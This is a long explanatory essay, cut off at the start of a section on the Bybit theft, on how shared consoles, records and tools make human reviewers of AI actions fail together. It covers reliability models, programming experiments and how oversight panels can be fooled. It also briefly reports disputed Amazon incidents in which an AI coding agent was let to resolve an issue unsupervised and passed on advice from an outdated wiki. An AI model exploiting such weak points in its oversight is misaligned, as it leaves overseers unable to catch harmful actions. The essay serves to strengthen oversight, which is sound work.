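# Independence of Human Reviewers in AI Oversight When They Share Tools or Infrastructure

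## Reviewer panels, approval thresholds and what independence means

Human oversight of an AI system often relies on a panel of reviewers, and a proposed action, output or release goes ahead only if enough of them approve. Panels have several members because each will overlook different things, so one catches what another misses. This protection weakens when the members read the same screen, look things up in the same database or consult the same AI assistant, because a single fault in a shared tool can mislead them all or lock them all out.

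A reviewer is a person whose verdict counts towards allowing or blocking what the AI system does. Advisers whose opinion doesn't count towards that decision are not reviewers, however expert they are. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The members of Ofqual's External Advisory Group were not reviewers in this sense. They could comment, but according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions), the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

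### Where several people review AI systems

Many of the recent examples concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The 2026 Singapore Consensus and its companion report on managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describe platforms from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and LangChain that use much the same design. The agent pauses before a consequential action, the platform shows a person structured information, and the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. That design needs only one decision-maker. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025), a proposal for governing such systems, would require several qualified people to approve any action above a set level of risk.

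In early 2026, Amazon announced "mandatory peer review for production access", which gives a colleague a part in deciding who or what can access live systems. The announcement followed a Financial Times report that linked an outage at Amazon's cloud business to Kiro, the company's AI coding assistant. The Stack relayed a senior employee's claim that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon disputed much of this and blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause trouble with any developer tool.

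Release decisions take the same form. An engineer writes a software change with an AI tool's help, and someone else must approve it before it reaches customers. Amazon began to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which drew on an internal email obtained by the Financial Times. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers, so it is disputed whether the rule exists. Requiring a second person's approval is still common in software, and a developer that asks several officers to sign off on a new model before launch has set up a panel in this sense.

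Data labelling is a less obvious case. Technology companies hire subcontractors whose workers train and check automated moderation tools. The EDPS notes that a worker may have only seconds to judge an item the tool has flagged. If several labellers mark the same item and the project keeps the majority label, a mistake they all make appears in the training data as consensus.

Finally, people from outside an organisation evaluate its systems. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This rate alone does not show whether officers checked the recommendations, since they would agree with an accurate tool most of the time whether they checked every case or none. Agreement within a panel is ambiguous in the same way, because three matching verdicts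 may come from three examinations of a case or, in effect, from one.

### Approval thresholds and the older rules behind them

An approval threshold of k of n lets an action go ahead once k of the n reviewers approve it. Any one reviewer can let an action through under a 1-of-3 rule or stop it under a 3-of-3 rule. A false approval is a harmful action that the panel allows, and a false block is an acceptable action that it stops. If the reviewers go on judging as they did before, raising k can only reduce false approvals and add false blocks. Such thresholds long predate AI. The two-person rule, familiar from the custody of nuclear weapons, bars anyone from carrying out a critical act alone. The four-eyes principle requires a second person to check or confirm another's decision. Both are 2-of-2 rules, but they guard against somewhat different things. The two-person rule is chiefly meant to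 prevent someone from acting alone, which it can do even if the second person's judgement adds little. An organisation that adopts it to catch honest mistakes needs the second person's judgement to help detect them.

The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person sees the first decision and then confirms or challenges it, from parallel review, in which two people judge at the same time without knowing each other's verdict. It recommends sequential review when there is time for deliberation, but says parallel review reduces bias from the first judgement.

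An approval threshold also needs a rule for what happens when reviewers don't respond. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for governing companies' AI agents in which a request for approval can end in approval, rejection or a timeout. After a timeout, the system either terminates the action or holds it. Both options fail closed, meaning that the system blocks actions when review is unavailable, whereas a system that fails open allows them.

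Reviewers are expensive, which limits how many a panel can have. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of one banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, against 20 to 25% for the AI model's usage. He is a vendor's officer, and one agent is weak evidence about others. Still, an organisation paying for a third reviewer at similar cost should want to know what that reviewer adds.

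### Three reviewers and one console

Suppose a company lets an AI agent propose payments to suppliers. Three reviewers see each proposal on the same web console, which shows the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the invoice. Each reviewer approves 10% of the harmful payments. For now, assume a 3-of-3 rule, meaning a payment goes out only if all three approve it.

Arrangements like this are fairly common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human stop-points for purchases above a certain value. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) calls for a fixed ceiling on what an agent may do without human sign-off, however confident the agent is, because the ceiling is meant to limit the damage from a wrong action, which confidence doesn't measure. IBM describes a product, built with the security firms Yubico and Auth0, that asks a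 person to approve a $500,000 transaction. The request goes through Auth0's identity service, so if a customer wanted three approvers, all three would presumably depend on that service.

The 10% is each reviewer's miss rate, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer approves. An organisation can estimate it by placing seeded cases, which have known right answers, among real ones. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection. The EDPS describes how the system inserts fictional threat items into the X-ray images that screeners examine and records which ones they miss. In the payments example, the seeded cases would appear on the same console as the real ones, so a miss rate measured while the console works cannot be used to estimate the miss rate when it fails.

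The company's risk depends on the joint miss rate, the share of harmful payments that all three reviewers approve. If their misses are independent, the company can multiply the individual rates, and the joint rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one harmful payment in a thousand. If the three reviewers always miss the same payments, the joint rate is one in ten, and the second and third reviewers add no protection. Individual miss rates of 10% are consistent with both of these joint rates and with any rate in between.

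### Independent in which sense?

Reviewers' error rates can be multiplied together if their errors are statistically independent, meaning that one reviewer's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. Let A, B and C be the events that the first, second and third reviewer approve a given harmful payment. The errors are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), if the same holds for the other two pairs, and if P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C). Even if two reviewers have approved a harmful payment, the chance that the third approves it is then still 10%.

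Much theory starts from this assumption. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) cautions that voters who do not influence one another can still be statistically dependent, because they may share evidence, concepts and methods, or surroundings such as noise or heat. The resulting correlation is usually positive, because one voter's error is some indication that the shared evidence was misleading, which would make the others more likely to be wrong too.

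Cases also differ in difficulty. Reviewers are independent *given the difficulty of the case* if, among equally difficult cases, one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. This is weaker than overall independence, and it doesn't justify multiplying the reviewers' overall miss rates to find how often they all miss the same case. Suppose four fifths of harmful payments are crude and no reviewer ever approves one, while the remaining fifth look so much like genuine invoices that each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of approving each one. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 10%, so multiplying the rates for three reviewers gives 0.1%. But all three approve an eighth of the difficult payments, which is 2.5% of all harmful payments, or 25 times as many. This happens even if the console works perfectly and the reviewers never speak to each other.

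Reviewers' errors may well be independent once every common cause is held fixed, including the difficulty of the case, the state of the console and the accuracy of the supplier records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this does not restore Condorcet's optimistic result, because people are usually wrong in some of the situations held fixed. On days when the console shows the wrong account number, for example, the three verdicts may be independent of one another, but each reviewer will miss nearly every payment that the wrong number conceals. The entry concludes that larger groups plausibly do better than smaller ones, but that the claim of near-infallibility for very large groups is untenable. For a payments panel, I take this to mean in practice that more people looking at the same records get closer to what the records support, which may not be the truth.

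Reviewers are organisationally independent when they have separate employers, managers or funding. This removes some pressures, such as a shared boss who wants the payments out by Friday, but it does not make their errors statistically independent. Suppose one reviewer works for the company, another for its bank and the third for an outside auditor, but all three check the supplier's account number in the same commercial directory. If the directory is out of date and its number matches the one on the screen, all three will approve an outdated number. Two colleagues at neighbouring desks could do better if one checked the directory and the other telephoned the supplier on a number from the original contract.

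A second evidence source helps the colleagues if they can check a case against it and it can be wrong without the other records being wrong. Three tools that display the same database count as one evidence source. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, reach a compatible conclusion in more abstract terms. They distinguish four notions of probabilistic independence between opinions and argue that which one applies depends on the network of causes behind those opinions, including the evidence people perceive in common. An organisation chart omits most of that network.

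### Common-mode failure

A shared component is any software, service, record, assistant or instruction that more than one reviewer relies on. A common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause makes several reviewers fail at once. The plainest case is a console that shows everyone the wrong account number. A console crash is also a common-mode failure, because nobody can vote. The panel then blocks every acceptable payment if it fails closed, or lets every harmful one through if it fails open.

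One of Amazon's retail incidents in early 2026 illustrates how a shared source could mislead a review panel, although no panel is known to have failed in it. According to Amazon's explanation, as quoted by Fortune, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause unrelated to AI and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. If a second engineer had checked the agent's advice against the same wiki page, the page would have confirmed it. A current record from another source, or a visible date on the page, might have revealed the error.

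Two other things can look like common-mode failure. One reviewer may approve a payment because another already has, which can happen without any faulty component. Two reviewers may also make unrelated errors on the same payment. For example, one may misread a decimal point while the other skips the invoice. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful payments will both approve about 1% of them by coincidence, so an occasional joint miss does not prove a shared fault.

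The main reason to distinguish the causes is that they have different remedies. Hiding verdicts until everyone has voted addresses influence but doesn't fix a wrong account number, and correcting the account number doesn't address coincidence. The usual remedy for shared components is separation of trust, which divides the components behind an approval among systems or parties so that no single one can determine the result. The causes can also combine, as when a console displays "two colleagues have approved". The console is a shared component working as designed, and it lets one reviewer influence the next.

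Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action, because users get used to the prompts and stop scrutinising them. If the agent sends all three reviewers four hundred routine payments on the last day of the month, they may all grow careless at the same time, and each may still believe that the other two are reading closely.

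So the figure of one in a thousand is correct only if each of the three reviewers catches nine in ten harmful payments and nothing raises or lowers their miss rates together, whether that is the difficulty of the payment, the console, the supplier records, the workload or a colleague's verdict. When can the company multiply the three miss rates, and how large is the error if it does so when it can't?

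## Calculating how a shared fault changes a panel's error rate

If the company multiplies the miss rates of reviewers whose errors are linked, the error in its estimate depends on both the approval rule and what the reviewers share.

Suppose three independent reviewers each miss 10% of harmful payments. Under a 3-of-3 rule, where all three must approve, a harmful payment goes out with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it goes out if exactly two reviewers miss it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.001), for a total probability of 0.028. Requiring the third approval therefore seems to cut false approvals by a factor of 28.

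### A fault that misleads every reviewer

Suppose the console shows a wrong account number for a fraction c = 0.02 of harmful payments, and the wrong number leads all three reviewers to approve them. Each reviewer's overall miss rate, m, stays at 10% to keep the comparison fair. The reviewers then make no more mistakes than before, but more of their mistakes fall on the same payments.

Out of every hundred harmful payments, a reviewer misses two because of the console and eight through ordinary error among the other 98. The miss rate while the console works, q, is therefore (m − c)/(1 − c) = 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082. Under a unanimity rule with n reviewers, a harmful payment goes out either because the fault misled everyone or because the console worked and all n reviewers erred separately:

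P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

For three reviewers this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00054, or about 0.0205. A 2-of-3 rule replaces qⁿ with 3q²(1 − q) + q³, the chance that at least two of the three err separately, and the result rises to 0.0385. The table shows the share of harmful payments that get through under several rules, both with this fault and with a much rarer one.

| Approval rule | Independent reviewers | Fault in 0.1% of harmful cases | Fault in 2% of harmful cases |
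|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.241 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.0285 | 0.0385 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0205 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0200 |

The shared fault raises false approvals most under the strictest rules, because they rely most on reviewers making mistakes independently. Three separate mistakes on one payment are rare, but the fault produces all three at once, so false approvals under the 3-of-3 rule rise about twentyfold. The 2-of-3 rule already let through 2.8% of harmful payments because of coinciding independent mistakes, and the fault raises that rate by a little over a third. The 3-of-3 rule is still safer than the 2-of-3 rule, but its advantage has shrunk from a factor of 28 to less than 2, and it still causes additional false blocks. False approvals fall slightly under the 1-of-3 rule, because fewer payments have at least one miss when the misses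 are concentrated on the same payments.

Adding reviewers can't bring the error rate below c, because it only shrinks the term (1 − c)qⁿ. A fourth reviewer lowers the unanimous panel's error rate from 0.0205 to 0.0200, which stops about five more of every ten thousand harmful payments. Halving the frequency of the fault, with m unchanged, would lower the three-person panel's rate to 0.0107. Replacing the third reviewer with someone who misses 10% of harmful payments but never relies on the console would lower it to 0.0027, which supports basing approval rules on the number of evidence sources as well as the number of reviewers.

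Even if the fault affects only one harmful payment in a thousand, it doubles the false approvals under the 3-of-3 rule. A company that wants to claim a false-approval rate near one in a thousand has to show that its console, supplier records and everything else its reviewers share mislead them much less often than that.

The company also has to know what its 10% miss rate includes. If it measured the rate with seeded cases on a working console, the 10% is q, not m, because it excludes misses caused by the fault. Each reviewer's true miss rate is then 11.8%. The 3-of-3 figure rises only slightly, to 0.0210, but the 2-of-3 figure rises to 0.0474.

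### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers met the same problem with backup pumps and generators, where one flood or one bad batch of parts can disable the spare along with the original. Their beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s, divides a component's failures into those that strike it alone and those that strike all its duplicates together. The share that strikes all of them is β. If each of n duplicates fails with probability Q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

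βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

In the payments example, Q is the miss rate, 0.1. Two of every ten misses come from the console, so β is 0.2 and βQ = c = 0.02. The approximation gives 0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, which matches the earlier result to four decimal places.

β is practical to use because engineers can estimate it from records of past failures of similar equipment, even where no one has seen a whole system fail. A company could estimate β for its reviewers in a similar way by recording, for each miss it discovers, whether the cause would have misled the other reviewers too. It should be cautious about borrowing a β from machinery, since engineers didn't develop that figure to describe human reviewers.

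The model is also crude because it assumes that a fault disables either one component or all of them. Suppose two reviewers use the company's web console while the third uses an older mobile version that still shows the right account number. A fault in the web console misleads two of the three reviewers, which defeats a 2-of-3 rule but not a 3-of-3 rule. Later versions of the method, such as the alpha-factor model, assign separate probabilities to failures of two components, three components and so on.

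### Cases that are hard for everyone

Repairing the console would not bring the panel's error rate down to one in a thousand. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why for N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes the majority's output. Hardware engineers usually multiplied failure rates because they assumed that duplicate parts wear out independently. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed the case where more programmers make mistakes on some inputs than on others.

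The same argument applies to reviewers. For each harmful payment x, let θ(x) be the share of reviewers in a large pool who would approve it. An obvious fraud might have a θ of 0.01 and a very good forgery a θ of 0.6. The average of θ over all harmful payments is the miss rate m of a reviewer picked at random.

Now pick two reviewers at random and let them judge separately. On payment x, both err with probability θ(x)². Their joint miss rate is the average of that square over all harmful payments, E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − m², and therefore

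joint miss rate of two reviewers = m² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the miss rates gives m², which leaves out the variance. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every harmful payment is equally hard to catch. By the same reasoning, the joint miss rate for three reviewers is E[θ³].

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each come up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, where the conditions are equally likely. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both do so together with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The effect grows with the spread in difficulty. In the earlier example, where a fifth of harmful payments fooled each reviewer half the time and the rest fooled nobody, the variance in the probability of a miss is 0.04, so two reviewers both miss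 5% of harmful payments rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates.

The same formula covers a console fault. θ is then 1 for the fraction c of payments that the fault affects and q for the others, so the variance of θ is c(1 − c)(1 − q)² = 0.0165. Two reviewers both miss 0.0265 of harmful payments, the same result as the common-fault formula gives for n = 2. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* makes the general point that variation in the chance of failure from one operating environment to another can account for common-mode failures. In this calculation, a day on which the records are wrong has the same effect as a day of unusually hard cases.

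A panel can fail far more often than independence would imply, even if its members' average miss rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee had no field data, so they assumed a pattern they thought plausible, in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the others. A single program then fails about twice in ten thousand runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate more than 100,000-fold. Under the assumed pattern, it reduces the rate only about a hundredfold, and getting the rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of five.

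They also showed that adding programs can make a majority vote worse if more than half of all programs fail on some inputs. If a certain forgery fools 60% of reviewers, a 2-of-3 rule allows it 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel would allow it almost every time. If approval must be unanimous, three reviewers would approve the forgery only 22% of the time, and a larger panel would do so even less often.

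These are all averages over pairs or panels drawn from the pool. Two particular reviewers may have quite different weaknesses, in which case they will do better than the average.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students in advanced computing classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any reference works. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. These cases differed for each program, because a shared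 set might have filtered out the common faults that the experiment was meant to find.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The test statistic in the paper implies that independent programs would have failed together on about 126, so joint failures were about ten times as common as multiplying the individual failure rates would predict. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

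Some of the shared mistakes were easy ones for people to make. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can look at the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, but whenever the second program failed, the first did too. The universities were on opposite sides of the country, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault turned up in programs from both. This shows fairly directly that organisational independence doesn't guarantee statistical independence.

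Knight and Leveson acknowledged the limits of their result. They had tested only one application, the programs ran to about a thousand lines at most, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They noted, however, that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the common faults. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence model predicts, not that it was useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later analysis of the faults by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how the teams worked would have done little to prevent correlated failures.

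Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. It used the original specification, the 200-case entry test and a million random inputs. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake, in which the program drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

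When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible trio of the 48 programs, voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. But one very poor program inflated the single-program average. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced the failure count only from 429 to 419. Voting worked very well against mistakes that only one program in a trio made, but did almost nothing about mistakes that two shared.

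Writing a program differs from approving a payment in that a program repeats its mistake every time it gets the same input, while a reviewer who misses a forgery on Friday might catch it on Monday. The experiments are still good evidence about the independence assumption, because it failed both when they tested it on people and when they later tested it on AI agents, who in each case worked separately but followed the same instructions.

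### Reviewers who find different cases hard

So far both reviewers have come from one pool and have found the same payments hard. Suppose instead that harmful payments come in two equally common types, forged invoices and changed account numbers. Alice, a former auditor, misses 2% of the forged invoices and 18% of the changed account numbers. Ben, a former bank employee, misses 18% of the forged invoices and 2% of the changed account numbers. Each misses 10% overall. But they both miss 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036 of the payments of either type, about a third of the 0.01 that independence would give.

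The general formula replaces the variance with a covariance. If a(x) and b(x) are the two reviewers' chances of missing payment x, and their errors are independent once x is fixed, then

joint miss rate = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the reviewers tend to find the same payments hard, and negative if one tends to be strong where the other is weak. For Alice and Ben it is −0.0064. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the same formula to an AI model that writes software and another that checks it, and proposes dividing the joint failure rate by the product of the separate rates. A ratio of 1 means independence. The ratio is 0.36 for Alice and Ben, and 2.65 for two reviewers who share the faulty console. Estimating the ratio for a real panel requires many seeded cases.

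Littlewood and Miller (1989) developed this idea for software. Under *forced diversity*, an organisation requires its teams to use different methods, instead of only keeping the teams apart and hoping that their methods differ. In theory, the result can be better than independence. Even if the covariance stays positive, little is lost by trying, since *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the outcome that Eckhardt and Lee calculated as the worst case. This is easiest to see when two methods are equally reliable and vary equally in difficulty, because their covariance can then be no larger than the variance that two users of the same method would share.

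The approval rule affects how easily an organisation can plan for diversity. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate different methods in certain systems that work as long as any one version works. These systems correspond to a unanimity rule, under which any one reviewer can stop a harmful payment. For two-out-of-three systems, the counterpart of a majority rule, they found no simple optimum without assuming conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

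Differences that look large may also have very little effect. Ron and colleagues varied the agent, the model and the programming language. They found 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Switching from Pascal to Rust doesn't correct a mistake about circles. Similarly, having one reviewer telephone the supplier would probably help the payments panel more than giving the three reviewers different brands of laptop.

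### What a larger panel converges to

Condorcet's jury theorem is a precise statement of what independence would buy. As Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, points out, it also requires every voter to pick exactly one of two options. For an odd number of voters who each err with probability m, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ C(n, k) mᵏ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

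where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. With m = 0.1, a majority of three allows 2.8% of harmful payments, a majority of five allows 0.86% and a majority of seven 0.27%. The rate goes on falling towards zero.

With the console fault of c = 0.02, the corresponding figures are 3.9%, 2.5% and 2.1%, and they level off at 2%. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a general version of this result in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004). In Condorcet's model, they argued, each juror's vote depends directly on the truth, with no other shared cause in between. In a courtroom, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes, so once the evidence is fixed, the votes carry no further information about what happened.

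Dietrich and List therefore assumed that jurors are independent given the evidence, and that each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideally competent person would. As such a jury grows, its majority verdict approaches that ideal interpretation. The probability that the verdict is correct approaches the probability that the evidence would not mislead an ideally competent person, which is usually less than 1. They also concluded that in some cases no jury, however large, could establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

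The console calculation assumed that the fault always misleads every reviewer. Dietrich and List's jurors, by contrast, sometimes misread the evidence, and misreading misleading evidence can lead to the right answer. If each reviewer reads the records correctly 90% of the time, all three will approve only 73% of the harmful payments that the records make look legitimate, and under a unanimity rule that share falls as the panel grows. This shouldn't reassure the company much, because the same misreadings would also block legitimate payments.

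### The effective number of reviewers

A manager who has heard all this may reasonably ask how many independent reviewers the panel is really worth. Statisticians have a standard answer, which they also use for surveys of people who live near one another. If the correlation between any two verdicts is r, then n reviewers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent verdicts divides the variance of a single verdict by n. If the verdicts correlate, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average varies as much as that of a smaller independent group. The formula gives the size of that group, which is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1.

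For harmful payments on the faulty console, r is the covariance, 0.0165, divided by the variance of one reviewer's verdict (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.18. Three reviewers are then equivalent to 2.2 independent reviewers, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1/r, about 5.4. These figures are useful for questions such as how precisely the panel's average score estimates the average for the whole pool of reviewers.

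Effective reviewer counts are a dangerous guide to joint misses because they can greatly understate them. For a panel with an effective size of 2.2 and a 10% miss rate per reviewer, the probability that every reviewer misses is 0.0205, but raising 0.1 to the power 2.2 gives about 0.006. For a very large panel, the true probability is 2%, more than five thousand times the roughly four in a million that the same calculation gives. False approvals under a unanimity rule depend on the few cases in which every reviewer fails at once, and the correlation contains little information about those cases because it describes pairs of reviewers, averaged over all harmful cases.

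Two panels can have the same individual miss rates and the same correlation but differ in how often all their reviewers err together. In Karge's paper, voters each copy an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise use their own judgement. The leader is exactly as accurate as they are, and the correlation between two votes is π². Suppose three payment reviewers each defer to such a leader, perhaps a respected colleague outside the panel, 30% of the time. The correlation is only 0.09, but all three reviewers together miss 0.54% of harmful payments, over five times the independent rate. A console fault that affects just under 1% of harmful payments also produces a correlation of 0.09, but all three then miss 1.06%.

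Correlation can improve a majority vote while making unanimous error much more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes three advisers who are all right 50% of the time, split two to one in favour of the right answer 30% of the time, and are all wrong 20% of the time. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between them is about 0.52. Their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for three independent advisers. But they are all wrong 20% of the time, compared with only 2.7% for independent advisers. An organisation that judged this trio by its majority accuracy would not notice the shared errors, and would be badly mistaken if it then switched to acting only on unanimous approval.

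Sasahara and colleagues also simulated larger panels. They gave each of 14 AI advisers a score on every question that combined a random component shared by all 14 with one specific to that adviser. An adviser was wrong if its score passed a cut-off, which they set so that each adviser was right 70% of the time. Independent advisers with this accuracy would all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying scores, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 66.

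For the same panels, Sasahara and colleagues calculated an effective size from how often the advisers split with at least two on each side. The result was 9.4 advisers at the lower correlation and 6.6 at the higher. Panels of that many independent advisers would be unanimously wrong about once in 80,000 questions and once in 2,800, respectively. The simulated panels were unanimously wrong roughly forty times as often, even though the effective sizes were fitted to those same panels. The data are synthetic, and the correlation among real reviewers could be higher or lower than either value. None of the simulated advisers had malfunctioned, and when all fourteen agreed, someone looking only at the answers could not have told whether they were right or wrong.

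## Finding the components that reviewers share

The company can't detect a shared fault from the reviewers' agreement, so it has to look for one in the components their verdicts depend on. It can do this by tracing one real payment from the invoice that started it to the money leaving the account.

Security engineers do something similar when they draw a data flow diagram, which uses shapes for the parts of a system and arrows for the information passing between them. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) includes one for human oversight in general. In it, reviewers receive operating data from the AI system, reports from its users, instructions from their superiors and guidelines from an outside advisory board. They also use an "oversight IT system", which includes all the software they need for the job and provides decision support. The diagram includes instructions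 and guidelines as inputs, which a list of software would leave out. But it has one symbol for all the reviewers and one for all their software, so it can't show which reviewer uses what. Ditz and colleagues expected anyone applying the diagram to add that detail. A diagram of a review panel needs a separate symbol for each reviewer and each stored record.

### Following one payment

The company should pick its payment from the bank statement rather than the review queue, because a payment that skipped review will appear only on the statement. It then works through eight steps.

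1. **Original record.** This is the document that everything else describes, such as the invoice, or the contract that gives the supplier's account number. The company should trace each record back to whoever first entered it, since one database may simply copy another.
2. **Log pipeline.** This software carries the record, and the agent's own activity log, to the place where reviewers can see them. It can drop, delay or alter entries on the way.
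3. **Selection.** Some rule decides which payments go to reviewers at all, perhaps by amount or by a risk score.
4. **Display or summary.** Reviewers rarely read the raw record. They read a screen, or a summary that a program or an AI assistant has written.
5. **Written guidance.** Checklists, policies and training notes tell reviewers what to look for and what they may ignore.
6. **Login and approval service.** This establishes who is voting, counts the votes and records the result.
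7. **Execution.** A program instructs the bank. It may send exactly what the reviewers approved, or it may look up some details again.
8. **Hosting.** The other components run on servers, networks and cloud accounts, which somebody administers.

At each step the company asks who relies on the component, whether a fault in it would mislead the reviewers or only stop them, and who would notice. The company can better identify who relies on it by watching the reviewers work than by interviewing them, because people often don't know where a tool gets its data. A fault that misleads every reviewer adds to c, the fraction of harmful payments on which the whole panel errs, while a fault that only stops the reviewers causes false blocks, provided the system fails closed.

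The answer to the third question should name a person who has something to compare. "The vendor would notice" is a poor answer if the vendor can see the account number on the screen but not the one on the invoice.

Recording who controls each component also helps. The security firm Trail of Bits groups components into "trust zones" by purpose, ownership or potential for damage, and examines every point where data crosses between zones. Its *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* advises clients to update this kind of map every three or six months and after any significant change. A panel's map goes out of date for the same reasons. For example, if one reviewer switches to a colleague's favourite lookup tool, the panel can lose a source of evidence without anyone deciding to drop it.

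### Five kinds of fault

The most familiar fault is wrong data, such as an old account number in the supplier file. Somebody notices it if they happen to have a record from another source, or when the supplier complains that its money hasn't arrived.

Missing data is harder to notice. A blank field may catch a reviewer's eye, but a fraud warning that never reached the console won't. The worst version occurs at the selection step. Suppose the selection rule omits a share s of harmful payments, which then go out without review, and the panel approves a share P of the harmful payments it does see. The total share that goes out is

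s + (1 − s)P

In the earlier calculation with the faulty console, P was 0.0205 under a 3-of-3 rule. If the selection rule also omits 1% of harmful payments (s = 0.01), the total rises to about 0.030. No approval threshold can reduce s. Seeded cases won't reveal these omissions if the tester places them directly in the review queue, because they then bypass the selection step.

If the display differs from what the system executes, an action can go wrong even when the reviewers make no mistakes. For example, they approve a payment to the right account, and the system sends the money to another. Checking the screen against a second record of the supplier's details doesn't help, because the two would match. To find this fault, somebody has to compare the payment the reviewers approved with the instruction the bank received.

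An outage prevents the reviewers from voting. If the system fails closed, payments stop and people notice quickly. If it fails open, payments continue without votes, and it may be a while before anyone checks for them.

A faulty update can cause any of the other four. It needs separate attention because it can reach components that the company has deliberately kept apart. Two consoles on separate servers protect the panel against a broken server, but if both install the same bad update, they will show the same wrong number. For any two components that look separate, the company should therefore find out who can change both at once.

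The next three cases come from outside AI oversight, but in each, several people confirmed something false while relying on a shared component.

### Bybit and the wallet interface

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that required at least three authorised people to sign each transaction. Bybit managed the wallet through Safe{Wallet}, a third-party web interface, and according to Trail of Bits, all of Bybit's signers used that interface.

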